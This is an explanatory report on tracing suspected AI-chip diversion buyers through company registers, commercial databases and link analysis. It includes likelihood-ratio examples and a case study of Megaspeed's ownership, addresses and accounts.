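The Dubai International Financial Centre and Abu Dhabi Global Market are financial free zones with their own company laws and registrars. Their online registers generally give more information about a company's officers than a licence search does. A chip buyer could have its holding company in one of these zones and its trading company in an ordinary free zone, so an investigator would need to search both registers.

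The UAE's main rules on beneficial owners are in *Cabinet Decision No. 109/2023 On the Regulation of the Real Beneficiary Procedures* (2023). They took effect on 16 November 2023 and apply to companies on the mainland and in the ordinary free zones, according to *Changes to the Ultimate Beneficial Ownership regulations*, a briefing by the law firm Baker McKenzie. The threshold for beneficial ownership is 25%, and companies have 15 days to report a change, according to *How to Register UBO UAE Online (2026)*, a marketing guide for businesses from Global Law Experts.

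UAE companies must keep separate registers of beneficial owners, shareholders and nominees. The rules don't cover the financial free zones, or companies wholly owned by the federal or a local government, and their subsidiaries (BBG Dubai, *Changes to Real Beneficiary Ownership Regulations*). A buyer that belongs to a government investment company may therefore have no beneficial-owner entry.

Beneficial ownership records go to the licensing authority. In a March 2026 notice, *Ultimate Beneficial Owner (UBO)* (2026), the free zone ANCFZ tells companies to submit them on request and within set deadlines. Unlike licences, these records cannot be searched publicly, so in practice journalists and foreign suppliers cannot see them. A supplier can refuse to sell unless the buyer provides its ownership papers, but it then has to rely on documents the buyer chose.

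There is little public evidence about individual UAE companies suspected of sending AI chips to China, and no well-documented case of tracing one through company registers stands out. This may reflect closed registers more than the size of the trade. Investigations of other Chinese interests in the UAE have needed evidence from outside the registers. GIJN's *Open Source Guide to Investigating Chinese Companies* describes one that began with leaked Dubai property records and led to a network in China, Singapore and the UAE. In another, researchers used state media reports and accounts of official meetings, as well as corporate filings, to argue that Chinese interests controlled a Dubai television network.

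### What commercial databases add

Qichacha and Tianyancha are Chinese services that automatically copy public information from government websites. They combine a company's entries into one profile and draw charts of its shareholders and subsidiaries, so an investigator doesn't have to look up each company separately. A chart for Ashlake could show Redfern, Stonebridge and the city fund on one page.

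They also let users search by person, which is probably how an investigator would have found Ashlake. The official site is organised by company, so it is of little use to someone who has only Guo's name. Some databases can list every company that has filed a particular phone number. Because aggregators save copies of records, one might still have Ashlake's old number if the company changed it after a newspaper wrote about it.

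Sayari and WireScreen are American companies that sell this kind of search to banks, government agencies and other clients. They link Chinese records to sanctions lists and records from other countries, and make the data searchable in English. OpenCorporates, a British company, gathers basic data from official registers around the world. It is useful for finding companies with the same name in several countries, but it doesn't show shareholders that a register doesn't publish.

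Sayari's *Chinese Corporate Records Reveal Foreign Investment in U.S. Energy Infrastructure* traces a Texas steel pipe maker to the city of Tianjin. Chinese corporate records showed that the city's state-assets body owned 100% of an investment company, TEDA Investment. Records from China's economic planning agency showed that TEDA Investment owned 100% of the pipe maker. Calculating the city's stake from these records is trivial, and the hard part was knowing that the planning agency had a record about the Texas company.

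The article ends with an invitation to contact Sayari's sales staff, and Sayari chose which success to advertise, so the case may not be typical. But it is easy to check because Sayari names the records it used and the pipe maker's own website confirmed the second link.

WireScreen's playbook calls for more caution. One of its three case studies, about a drone maker checking its suppliers, is a composite rather than a real case. The other two are news stories that drew on trade data and public registries as well as WireScreen. For one, a *New York Times* investigation of a Singapore chip buyer, reporters also visited sites in four countries and interviewed more than 30 people. None of the cases shows how often the database makes a false connection, which a user would most need to know.

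The playbook also treats complicated ownership as a likely sign of deception. That is reasonable when investigating hidden wealth, but ordinary multinational groups have complicated ownership too.

Chinese rules and commercial restrictions make this data harder to get from abroad. GIJN reports that many Chinese databases block foreign users or require a Chinese mobile number registered under the user's real name. The main public database of court judgments added 19.2 million cases in 2020 but only 5.1 million in 2023. Officials put the figure for 2024 at 9.7 million.

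### How the databases go wrong

The most common danger in a search by person is that the database merges people who share a name. The databases match people largely by name, and many people in China have the same one. They also analyse other data to tell namesakes apart, but GIJN warns that they can't do this with complete accuracy. If a database confuses Guo with a namesake who runs a military supplier, its chart will show a false link between Larkmoor and the Chinese military. Treating one man as two would hide a real link.

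Old copies cause subtler errors. Suppose Stonebridge sold shares in Redfern in March, cutting its stake from 70% to 30%, but the database last copied Redfern's entry in February. The chart would still show the fund with 33.6% of Ashlake and a majority at every level. The true figure would be 60% × 30% × 80%, or 14.4%, and the fund would probably have lost control. Every link would look equally current unless the database showed when it copied each entry.

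Sometimes a reader can't tell where an ownership link came from. ITIF's report puts the state-assets commission's stake in Continental Aerospace Technologies at 46.4% but doesn't list the stakes between AVIC and the engine maker, so a reader can't multiply them to check the figure. It may well be right, but a missing ownership route or an outdated shareholding would change it, and a reader couldn't detect either from the percentage alone.

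Even an accurate chart shows only registered relationships. Ashlake's chart would list Guo's 40% stake whether he owned the shares or held them for a friend, because aggregators don't have access to China's beneficial-owner filings.

Barboza advises users to treat a data platform as a source of leads and to find the original document before publishing. Here, that means opening the official entries for Ashlake, Redfern and Stonebridge and checking that the social credit codes match. If the stakes differ from those in the chart, the investigator should look for a recent transfer before deciding which is wrong. Before writing that Ashlake's Guo also founded Larkmoor, the investigator needs more than a matching name, such as a matching signature or home address.

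## How much shared addresses, directors and phone numbers prove

Larkmoor in Hong Kong and Ashlake in Shenzhen, the two invented companies connected with Mr Guo, list the same phone number in their filings. Noticing this is a simple form of link analysis. A computer can do the same for millions of companies, but most of the links it finds are innocent, so the hard part is deciding which ones matter.

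### From filings to a graph

The investigator starts by collecting the current and old filings of each company under investigation and noting the date and source of each detail. Programs can do much of the reading, but their results are uneven. *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (2026) describes a program that extracts names from register notices. The program found about 96% of the people and was almost always right about them, but it found only 65% of the other companies in the notices, and 28% of the roles it assigned were wrong. An error about a role could make someone who resigned years ago appear to be running the company.

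The next step is to make addresses comparable. "Rm 1203, 12/F, Kestrel Centre" and "Unit 1203, Kestrel Ctr, Kowloon" are probably the same office, but a computer treats them as different until someone splits them into building, floor and unit. If the program drops the unit number, though, every tenant of a forty-storey tower seems to share an office. Hong Kong has no postcodes, so its addresses are harder to match than Dutch ones, which can be identified by postcode and house number alone.

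Names are harder to match because the same Chinese surname can be spelled in several ways. The surname 郭 is Guo in pinyin, the standard mainland spelling, but usually Kwok in Hong Kong and Kuo in Taiwan. Mr Lau, Tidewell's shareholder, would probably be Liu in a mainland record. Different characters can also have the same spelling. *Bayesian Record Linkage with Application to Chinese Immigrants in Raleigh-Durham (ChIRDU) Study* (2023) searched for 509 Chinese immigrants in a commercial American database. For 71% of them, the first or last name had a different spelling in Wade-Giles, an older system that spells Cai as Tsai. Surnames alone produced about 140,000 matches and first names about 10,000, but only 441 matched on both.

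Matching company names requires a similarity cut-off. Garcia-Bernardo, Witteman and Vlaanderen (2021), in *Uncovering the Size of the Illegal Corporate Service Provider Industry*, compared the three-letter fragments in Dutch company names and gave rare fragments more weight. Vistra Management Services and Vita Management Services scored 80%, although they are different companies. Sempter Fidelis and Sempter Fidelis Beheer, which belong to the same group, scored 92%. The researchers chose a cut-off of 90% after reviewing the results, and another country's names might need a different figure.

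The investigator can then build a graph in which each company, person, address and phone number is a point, and each filing that connects two of them adds a line between them. Larkmoor and Ashlake each have a line to the same phone number, so the two companies are two steps apart. The investigator should also record dates for each line, because if Larkmoor had given up the number years before Ashlake got it, the connection would probably mean nothing.

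### Matching names with language models

Entity resolution means deciding whether two records describe the same person or company, and language models have become good at it. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) presents 755,540 pairs of records from sanctions lists, company registers and similar sources. Analysts had judged whether the records matched in about two thirds of the pairs, and the other labels followed automatically from those judgments.

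The older matching software that OpenSanctions used found 99.4% of the true matches, but it also wrongly matched about 62% of the pairs that were different. It scored two men on a Pakistani list 0.98 out of 1 because they had the same name, although they had different fathers and identity numbers. OpenAI's GPT-4o found 99.1% of the true matches and wrongly matched only about 4% of the different pairs. The test pairs were fairly hard to judge because a program had already discarded those with nothing in common.

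Those results may not carry over to Chinese companies. The language models made many of their mistakes on names in different scripts, and only 0.4% of the records had names in Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters. The standard prompt in the tests also included an instruction to assume a match unless something conflicted. That is reasonable if the records contain birth dates or identity numbers. The mainland Chinese register publishes neither for legal representatives, so a model with this prompt would tend to treat different people with the same name as one person.

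Other researchers are working on names that standard tools handle badly. Chourasia, Kapoor and Patil (2026), in *Structure-Guided Entity Resolution*, trained a model first to break names into parts and then to match them, and tested it on Indian identity data. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026) covers Turkish names. It describes itself as the first known study on public data to test how well a program follows a written policy for sanctions-screening alerts and to count both false alarms and real matches that the program dismissed.

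### Why a rare detail counts for more

A graph of a large register contains far more links than anyone can check, so the investigator has to rank them. One common method gives each shared detail a weight of

log(N/n)

where N is the number of companies in the data and n is the number that share the detail. The table uses base-10 logarithms and an imaginary register of one million companies.

| Shared detail | n | N/n | Weight |
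|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | 3 | 333,333 | 5.5 |
| Small service provider's office | 500 | 2,000 | 3.3 |
| Mass-registration address | 37,000 | 27 | 1.4 |
| Something every company has | 1,000,000 | 1 | 0 |

Bingham (2026), in *When Concealed Links Cannot Be Recovered*, found an address with 37,000 connections in a database of leaked offshore records.

The formula comes from comparing two explanations for a match. If one person runs both companies from the same phone, their numbers are certain to match. If the companies are unrelated and pick their numbers at random, the chance that the second has that number is about n/N. The match is therefore N/n times as likely under the first explanation as under the second. Taking the logarithm of this ratio lets an investigator add the weights of several links instead of multiplying large ratios.

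Bingham uses a similar formula, Adamic–Adar, in which a shared detail counts for 1/log n. With natural logarithms, the phone number in the table would score 0.91 and the mass-registration address about 0.10.

The ratio of 333,333 depends on the assumption that unrelated companies choose their phone numbers at random, but many of them hire an accountant who puts the accountant's own number on the form. The value of n can also be too low. A commercial aggregator that covers only 2% of companies might show three users of a number that 150 companies use.

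Even a correct weight measures only the evidence that two companies are connected, so three restaurants that a family runs from one phone number would also score 5.5.

### A worked example

To judge whether a company is a front, an investigator needs to know how much more common a detail is among fronts than among honest firms. Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio. The figures in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

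Suppose that 1% of the small trading firms that order AI servers are fronts. Larkmoor is one of these trading firms, and its registered address is a service provider's office that many other companies also use. If 60% of fronts and 20% of honest firms use such an address, the address has a likelihood ratio of 60/20, or 3. Larkmoor's phone number appears in the filings of only three firms, which report no common owner. If 20% of fronts and 0.5% of honest firms share a number in this way, the ratio for the phone number is 40.

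The calculation uses odds. A probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, and each likelihood ratio multiplies them:

1/99 × 3 × 40 = 1.21

Odds of 1.21 to 1 are a probability of 1.21/2.21, or about 55%.

Now suppose the phone belongs to a small agent that files forms for all three firms. Fronts and honest firms both use agents, so the ratio for the phone number might be only 2. The odds become 1/99 × 3 × 2, or 0.06, and the probability is about 6%. The same calculation is easier to follow with 10,000 firms:

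| Firms with these details | Fronts | Honest firms | Share that are fronts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All firms | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Crowded address | 60 | 1,980 | 3% |
| Crowded address, and an unexplained number shared by three firms | 12 | 10 | 55% |
| Crowded address, and a filing agent's number | 12 | 198 | 6% |

Both results depend heavily on the starting figure of 1%. If only one firm in 10,000 were a front, the probability that a firm with both the address and the unexplained phone number is a front would be about 1%. If one in ten were, it would be 93%. A search of a whole register is closer to the first case, while an investigator who starts with a firm from a suspicious shipping record may be closer to the second.

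### Several links with one cause

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the details are independent both among fronts and among honest firms. Within each group, knowing that a firm has the crowded address must not change how likely it is to have the shared phone number. Links that come from the same agent are far from independent.

Suppose a service provider gives every client its address, phone number, email address, company secretary and nominee director. An investigator finds that Larkmoor shares all five with a known front and gives each match a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying the five ratios gives 243, which raises the probability from 1% to 71%.

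But all five matches arise because both companies hired the same provider. Once the investigator knows about the address, the other four matches are certain whether or not Larkmoor is a front. Each therefore has a ratio of 1, so the combined ratio is still 3 and the correct probability is 3%.

The 6% in the worked example is also too high if one agent supplied both the address and the phone number. The phone number then adds no evidence beyond the address, and the answer is again 3%. It could add some if Larkmoor had chosen two separate agents.

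In general, the investigator should calculate the ratio for a second detail only among companies that already have the first. Reliable figures for that rarely exist, so it is safer to group the links by their likely cause and count each group once. Two databases that copied the same annual return also count as one piece of evidence.

### New companies, small capital and missing websites

Investigators also look for warning signs within a single company, and likelihood ratios apply to these too. If 80% of fronts and 40% of honest server buyers had registered since October 2022, a registration date in that period would have a ratio of 2. On its own, it would raise the probability that a company is a front from 1% to about 2%.

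Some of these signs appear in official US guidance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists eleven new red flags for sellers of AI chips, along with checks to make on new customers. The bureau describes the list of red flags as incomplete, and it also has an older general list.

| Sign | Place in the 2025 guidance | Possible innocent reason |
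|---|---|---|
| Little or no presence online | Red flag | A small wholesaler finds customers through contacts |
| Address shared with a party on a US restricted list, or similar to one | Red flag | Both firms rent from the same provider |
| End user's address is a virtual office, law office or shipping company | Red flag | The firm gave its mailing address by mistake |
| Business that does not fit the order | Example of a red flag | The firm has moved into a new trade |
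| Phone number from the wrong country | Example of a red flag | A foreign owner kept an old number |
| Incorporation after October 2022 | Check on new customers | Demand for AI attracted new firms |
| Small capital beside large purchases | Not included | Customers pay in advance |
| Changed business description | Not included | The old business failed |
| Director with many posts | Not included | The director works for a service provider |

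The first two red flags on the official list cover customers who had never received advanced AI chips before October 2022 and customers whose purchases rose sharply afterwards. The AI boom started at almost the same time, so these flags probably describe most of the honest buyers too.

A director with many posts is usually a professional. Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues report that about half of the directors in the Dutch data who managed more than thirty companies worked for licensed service providers. Others were in fund management, property or food processing.

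A large order from a company with little capital, as in Tidewell's case, is more interesting because the two facts don't fit together. Somebody else must have provided the money or credit, and the investigator can try to find out who.

These signs also often occur together for harmless reasons. A company formed last year is likely to have little capital, no accounts on file and a poor website, so multiplying the ratios for all four signs would mostly count the company's newness four times. Each sign may also become less useful once it is public, because a website costs very little and anyone who knows that sellers check the date of incorporation can buy an older company.

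### Checking a link by hand

An investigator checking by hand should start with the original filings to establish why two companies share a detail. For Larkmoor's phone number, the easiest test is to compare it with the filing firm's number on the first page of the annual return. If they match, the number almost certainly belongs to the filing firm. If they differ, the investigator can search trade directories or older filings for Larkmoor's number, or call it.

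Shared addresses have many ordinary causes besides service providers. Relatives may run separate businesses from one flat, a landlord may register companies in a building he owns, or a firm may move into an office whose last tenant never updated its filing. Unit numbers and tenancy dates explain many of these cases. A visit can show whether servers could plausibly be delivered there, though an empty office means little if the company only uses the address for letters.

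When two companies list directors with the same name, the first thing to check is whether they are the same person. If they are, the director may be a nominee, an investor with several businesses, or an employee whom a corporate group has appointed to all its subsidiaries. Dates also matter. A man who resigned from one company in 2019 and joined another in 2024 links the two much less closely than one who was running both when one of them ordered the chips.

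A shared address can sometimes help identify a related firm. *Prediction of ESG Compliance using a Heterogeneous Information Network* (2018) describes a Japanese firm that police exposed in 2008 for trying to export luxury goods to North Korea, in breach of United Nations sanctions. Putting that firm on a sanctions list would not have stopped all the illegal exports. The contact details of another company in the case led to a second firm, which had the same registered address as the first. The address alone would have been much weaker evidence, but police had already exposed the first firm, and shipping and shareholder records also pointed towards the second.

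### Programs that look for illicit companies

Researchers have tried to automate this work by training programs on companies with a known record. Two measures of how well these programs work are recall, the share of illicit companies they flag, and precision, the share of their flags that are correct.

The Dutch study is the closest to link analysis. Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues looked for people who provide directors to companies but lack the licence that Dutch law requires for this. From a database of 1.9 million companies, they took the 36,543 directors with at least three posts and described each one with 48 indicators, such as how many of the director's companies share an address or have foreign owners. For each of 909 directors known to work for licensed providers, a program listed the 100 most similar directors, and it flagged anyone who appeared on at least three of these lists.

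It flagged 97.5% of the licensed directors, along with 2,944 other people. The researchers checked 100 of those others by hand and judged 11 to be at high risk of working illegally, though no court had ruled on them. That rate is about ten times better than picking directors at random, but at least two thirds of the people on the list were probably innocent, and the checkers could not decide about many of the rest. The team had deliberately used broad criteria because it wanted to estimate the size of the illegal trade. It estimated that there were 402 unlicensed directors, with a range of 212 to 668.

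Other studies report much higher precision, mostly because illicit companies made up a large part of their test data. Jofre, Bosisio and colleagues (2021), in *Money laundering and the detection of bad companies*, used data on 3.06 million firms in nine European countries, with labels from a commercial database of sanctions and enforcement actions. They scored each firm on how long its ownership chain was compared with those of similar firms, how many of its owners were in officially blacklisted or greylisted countries, and how often the chain ended in a trust or fund. They did not use shared addresses or phone numbers.

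A standard statistical model identified 83% of the sanctioned companies in a test sample, and 87% of the companies it flagged as sanctioned actually were. But half of the companies in that sample were sanctioned, compared with 117 of the 3.06 million in the full data, or about one in 26,000. If the model performed equally well on the full data, it would correctly flag about 97 companies and wrongly flag about 392,000, so only about one flag in 4,000 would be right.

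The 83% score may be too high. To get enough examples, the researchers drew 1,170 cases from the 117 companies, with repeats, apparently before separating the training data from the test data, which would put some companies in both. The labels also have problems. The database showed an owner with an enforcement record for 51% of British companies, compared with 0.3% to 3.2% of companies in the other countries. The researchers note that better coverage of Britain could explain part of the gap. A later version, *Financial crime risk assessment* (Jofre, Bosisio and Riccardi, 2024), covered 2.6 million firms in eight countries and again reported strong predictive power.

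In *Shell Companies* (2021), Tiwari, Gepp and Kumar compared 208 British shell companies from corruption cases collected by Transparency International UK with 205 others from the British register that they assumed were clean. They built a graph from public records, scored how similar and how central the companies were, and gave the scores to decision-tree programs, which classified between 88% and 98% of the companies correctly. The journal version, *Using data analytics to distinguish legitimate and illegitimate shell companies* (2025), gives the same range. The task may have been unusually easy, because companies from the same scandal tend to share directors and addresses, while a sample from the whole register would have few such links.

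Cariello, De Simoni and Iezzi (2024) built a model to find Italian firms that organised crime has infiltrated. It caught 81% of the infiltrated firms in the test, and 84% of the firms it flagged were infiltrated. It also wrongly flagged 10% of lawful firms. Those figures imply that about four in ten firms in the test were infiltrated.

The last column of the table gives the precision each model would have if 1% of companies were illicit, as in the worked example. Tiwari and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so the calculation for their models assumes equal accuracy on illicit and clean companies.

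| Model | Recall | Lawful firms wrongly flagged | Reported precision | Precision if 1% are illicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jofre and colleagues, sanctioned companies | 83% | 13% | 87% | 6% |
| Cariello and colleagues | 81% | 10% | 84% | 8% |
| Tiwari and colleagues, lowest accuracy | 88% | 12% | Not given | 7% |
| Tiwari and colleagues, highest accuracy | 98% | 2% | Not given | 31% |

A list on which 6% or 8% of the names are right could still be useful to an agency with the staff to check them all, but publishing it would be a serious mistake because more than 90% of the names would be wrong.

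Nobody appears to have tested a model of this kind on companies that diverted AI chips. The sanctions lists in the 2021 European study included some from BIS, but the data dated from June 2019, more than three years before the chip controls began. A good test would also be hard to arrange because it would need many proven chip fronts, and most of the known cases are still allegations. Chip fronts may also look different from money-laundering fronts, since a chip buyer has to receive heavy equipment and deal with a manufacturer's sales staff.

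Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate the effectiveness of thorough customer checks, including searches of corporate filings, as "medium". They recommend automated platforms for the searches because the work takes a lot of time, but warn that a platform with incomplete or old data could miss a sophisticated buyer. They give a "low" rating to comparing a customer's stated use of the chips with its line of business.

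### Owners who leave no links

Link analysis works best on people who appear in many filings, but the owner of a front has good reason to stay out of them. Bingham measured how much this matters using the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists' database of offshore leaks, which covers about 814,000 entities and includes 84,172 known links between a company and its beneficial owner. Bingham removed those links and tested whether a program could work them out from the rest of the graph. In each test, the program had to choose between the real owner and another owner with the same number of remaining links, so guessing would be right half the time.

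About one in five owners had no other links, and for them the program did no better than guessing. It was right 56% of the time for owners with one link and 67% for those with two or three. For owners with more than forty links it was right 96% of the time, but there were only 176 such cases. Searching the data for the names of owners without links would seldom have helped, because 95% of these owners had a name that appeared nowhere else in it.

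Bingham also proves that when several people have identical positions in the graph, no method based only on the graph's shape can pick out the right one more often than chance. The Singapore search for Tidewell ended with four people who had been directors alongside Mr Lau, one of whom was Mr Ren. If nothing else in the graph distinguishes the four, even the best such method would pick Mr Ren only one time in four.

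Service providers are much easier to find than owners because they appear in so many filings. In the offshore data, the busiest 1% of intermediaries accounted for 63% of recorded links between intermediaries and companies. Bingham therefore recommends studying the firms that make concealment possible. An investigator who identifies the provider behind one proven front could look through its other clients, although most would probably be honest.

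### The unknown rate of false accusations

Nobody knows how often link analysis leads an investigator to accuse an honest company. Investigators publish the names of firms that looked suspicious but seldom report how many others they checked and dropped. It is also often unclear whether their suspicions were correct. If prosecutors never charge a firm, it may be innocent, or they may lack evidence or jurisdiction over a company abroad.

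Tests can also overstate how well the method works. Bingham describes one in which a program must distinguish each hidden owner from people who are visibly connected to the company. A program can do well by always choosing the person with no visible connection, because hidden owners usually have none. It scored 0.99 out of 1 on this test but only 0.58 on a fair one, where guessing would score 0.5. Bingham warns that it is easy to claim to have identified hidden owners, and that the people named can suffer real consequences.

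Researchers could run a better test by mixing the records of proven chip fronts with those of many ordinary server buyers and asking investigators to pick out the fronts without knowing which is which. The share of ordinary buyers among their picks would be a first estimate of the rate of false accusations. Until someone does this, a figure like Larkmoor's 55% is no more reliable than the guesses behind it. Even if those guesses were right, an investigator who publicly accused every firm that reached 55% would wrongly accuse about 45 of every 100.

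## Megaspeed: one chip buyer traced through filings in several countries

Megaspeed International is a Singapore cloud-computing company that rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia and is the region's largest buyer of Nvidia chips. It imported about 136,000 of them, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data cited in Thairath's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation. US officials have been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 over possible export control violations. They had announced no charges by late November 2026, and Megaspeed denies sending any chips to China illegally.

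Reporters have looked up Megaspeed or its affiliates in the registers of six countries. Most of these searches took place in November 2026, after news of a personal relationship between a former Megaspeed executive and Nvidia's chief executive drew attention to the company. Many of the filings were already a year or more old.

### Three owners in one year

Most of the ownership history is in Singapore's register. Two articles describe the entries: Liang's *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm* (2026) and AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), a Reuters report. The table adds later filings from other countries.

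| Date | Event | Document |
|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | Formation of 7Road International in Singapore | Singapore register |
| March 2023 | Change of name to Megaspeed International; transfer to Huang Le Limited; Huang Le becomes director and managing director | Singapore register |
| October 2023 | Formation of Swiftdata; Tan Yong Pong becomes its director on the 31st | Singapore register |
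| November 2023 | Transfer of Megaspeed to Swiftdata; Tan replaces Huang Le as director | Singapore register |
| 2024 | Formation of American and Australian affiliates | Delaware and Australian filings |
| June 2024 | Pledge of equipment by Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix | Malaysian register |
| April 2026 | Change of Swiftdata's registered address | Singapore register |

Tan is now the sole director of both Megaspeed and Swiftdata, and Swiftdata owns all 10 million of Megaspeed's shares. Reuters spells his name Tan Yong Peng, but the positions and dates match, so this is almost certainly the same man. His identity number, which Singapore's register sells, would confirm whether it is.

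According to the Bloomberg investigation, the seller in March 2023 was 7Road Holdings, a large Chinese gaming company, and Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang, controlled Huang Le Limited, a British Virgin Islands company. Bloomberg describes Swiftdata as a shell company that Tan owns.

The simplest test for a newly formed buyer is its incorporation date, and US guidance from 2025 recommends that sellers check whether a new customer was formed after October 2022. Megaspeed would pass, since *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) puts its incorporation in September 2015. Swiftdata would fail, but a seller would find it only by looking up Megaspeed's shareholder.

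In practice, Megaspeed was a new business in 2023. It had a new name, a new owner and a new managing director, and its assets the year before were $75, according to Singapore records reported by Hong Kong media and cited in *Megaspeed's megafast money* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026). A filter based on the last change of name or owner would have flagged it, along with many honest firms that had been bought and renamed. 7Road sold a subsidiary it already had, two years before the guidance appeared, and nothing suggests that anyone chose an old company to get past the check.

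The second sale came just as US law began to give more weight to ownership. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company, anywhere in the world, whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The bureau announced the rule in October 2023. Swiftdata was founded that same month and took over Megaspeed in November. According to Bloomberg, Megaspeed officially became an Nvidia Cloud Partner four days after the change of owner.

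The timing of the sale has both an innocent and a suspicious explanation, and the filings look the same in either case. A company that wanted to comply with a rule about Chinese parents could have done so through a real sale to a buyer in Singapore. But if Tan holds the company for someone else, the sale could have hidden a parent that would have triggered the licence requirement.

A more telling problem is who ran Megaspeed after the sale. The register shows Huang Le leaving office in November 2023. But Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Departments of Commerce and Justice described her as having been chief executive in June 2025, when Commerce agents interviewed her. Megaspeed says she left on 30 August 2025. So for at least nineteen months, the register apparently named Tan as director while US officials understood that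 someone else was in charge.

A chief executive need not be a director, but Singapore companies are supposed to report both. Megaspeed did not answer Liang's question about which role she held before she left. Whatever the explanation, a supplier that checked only the list of directors in 2024 would have missed the person it most needed to ask about.

### Earlier Chinese state investment

Several organisations have linked Megaspeed to the Chinese state, in different terms. C4ADS concluded in September 2026 that Megaspeed has a web of ultimate beneficial owners who "may have ties" to China. *The 'Red Flags' Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed* (Ganguly, 2026), a TIME article published that November, reported that corporate records connect Megaspeed to past Chinese state investment through a complex web of companies. *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, a New York Times investigation from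 October 2025, described 7Road as a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state-backed ties.

A letter published by Senator Cotton's office (2025) used the firmest wording. It asked the Commerce Department to investigate Megaspeed and called 7Road "Chinese government-owned". The letter cited a recent report on Megaspeed, probably the one in the *Times*, but "government-owned" is a stronger claim than "state-backed ties". A government investor may hold a small stake with no control, and a historical investment may have ended years ago.

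To assess the link, an investigator needs to know how large the state's stake was and when it began and ended. Suppose, for illustration, that a state fund held 10% of 7Road's parent until 2022, and that the parent owned all of 7Road International. The fund would have indirectly owned 10% of a company with $75 in assets, and would have sold that stake before the company bought any Nvidia chips. If the fund had kept its stake in the parent until 2024, its recorded interest in Megaspeed would still have ended in March 2023, when 7Road sold the company.

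State investment in 7Road is therefore relevant to Megaspeed's origins, but it is weak evidence about who controlled the purchases of 2024 and 2025. It would be much stronger evidence if the 2023 sales changed only the names on the register. Signs of that might include an unpaid purchase price, an option for the seller to buy the company back, or 7Road staff who kept running it. C4ADS's "may have ties" is an inference from this kind of ownership history, and is suitably cautious.

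### A design studio, a newsagent and empty offices

In April 2026, Swiftdata moved its registered address from an office building in Jurong East to a unit in Midview City, a Singapore business complex. Liang went there on 11 November and learned that an interior design firm uses the unit. Its co-founder said the firm had been there for more than four years and was the only occupier. He said he did not know Swiftdata or Megaspeed, and thought somebody must have used the address without the firm's knowledge. Other tenants on the floor had not met anyone from Swiftdata.

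The register lists Khloe Ng Wei Shi as the company secretary of Swiftdata, Megaspeed, the design firm, and a holding company that uses the same address. Someone who files forms for several companies could have given one client's address for another, by mistake or for convenience. The register does not show who chose the address or why.

The shared address and the shared secretary probably have one cause, so an investigator should count them as a single link. That link connects the design firm to a secretary and has no obvious bearing on chips. It is weaker still because Swiftdata moved months after the last imports Bloomberg counted. The remaining evidence is that reporters could not find the sole shareholder of a company with billions of dollars in assets at its official address, which could also happen with many lawful shell companies.

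EconoTimes' *Megaspeed Filings List Australian Newsagent as Kai Kang's Home Address* (2026), which summarises a Reuters investigation, reports that 29-year-old Kai Kang is the only listed officer of Megaspeed's American and Australian affiliates. Reuters also found Kang listed as a director of Megaspeed companies in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. The filings give his home address as a shop in Seymour, a town in Victoria, Australia. His mother told Reuters that she had run the shop for about sixteen years, that Kang lived in Shanghai and that he had no role in the business. Reuters could not reach Kang.

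The matches on Kang's name across five registers are very unlikely to be coincidental, because every company has Megaspeed in its name. Matching on a person's name alone would normally be risky. The Australian filing also lists the group's Singapore parent as a shareholder and gives Kang's place of birth as Shanghai. Few registers publish a place of birth, and having one would help distinguish Kang from someone with the same name.

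Kang may simply be an employee whom the group put on each subsidiary's board, and people who live abroad often use a parent's address. The address could matter more in Australia, where company law requires a private company to have at least one director who ordinarily lives in the country. If Kang was the only director and already lived in Shanghai in 2024, the company may have broken that rule, but this would not be evidence that chips went to China.

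Megaspeed's offices appear to be empty. AFP's *Megaspeed* (2026) describes locked glass doors at the Singapore headquarters, where neighbours had not seen anyone for months. The Thai company's registered address was a two-desk office in a Bangkok coworking space. A concierge in Sydney told Reuters that the Australian affiliate's address was a virtual office. A business with revenue of nearly $300 million would normally have some visible staff, although a cloud company keeps its servers in data centres and may need few desks. Megaspeed had also been under investigation in two countries for more than a year when AFP visited, and may have sent people home.

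### Accounts that point to an outside funder

The accounts are more informative than the addresses. Megaspeed must file them because its shareholder is another company, so it does not qualify for the exemption for small private firms.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Total assets | $32.9 million | Almost $3 billion |
| Total liabilities | $22.9 million | Almost $3 billion |
| Revenue | Almost zero | $294.3 million |
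| Loss after tax | $21,283 | $20 million |

The owner's stake (assets minus liabilities) was about $10 million at the end of 2023. That fits AsiaOne's report that financing activities brought in $10 million that year, so the owner probably paid in about that much. Bloomberg found only $5.7 million in cash at the end of the year.

In 2024, Megaspeed's total assets grew about ninetyfold and its liabilities grew by almost as many dollars, so outside money funded nearly all of the growth. The totals alone do not show whether that money came from lenders, suppliers who gave credit or customers who paid in advance. The loss of $20 million was twice the $10 million its owner had put in, so Megaspeed would have ended the year owing more than it owned unless someone added capital.

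Megaspeed's cash-flow statement shows only $844,555 spent on investing activities in 2024, which looks odd beside these totals. A company that pays cash for servers it means to keep normally records the payment there, and $844,555 would buy three or four servers with eight H100 chips each. Suppliers may have given Megaspeed credit, or subsidiaries may have paid for the servers if the statement covers only the Singapore company. The notes to the accounts may show whether either happened.

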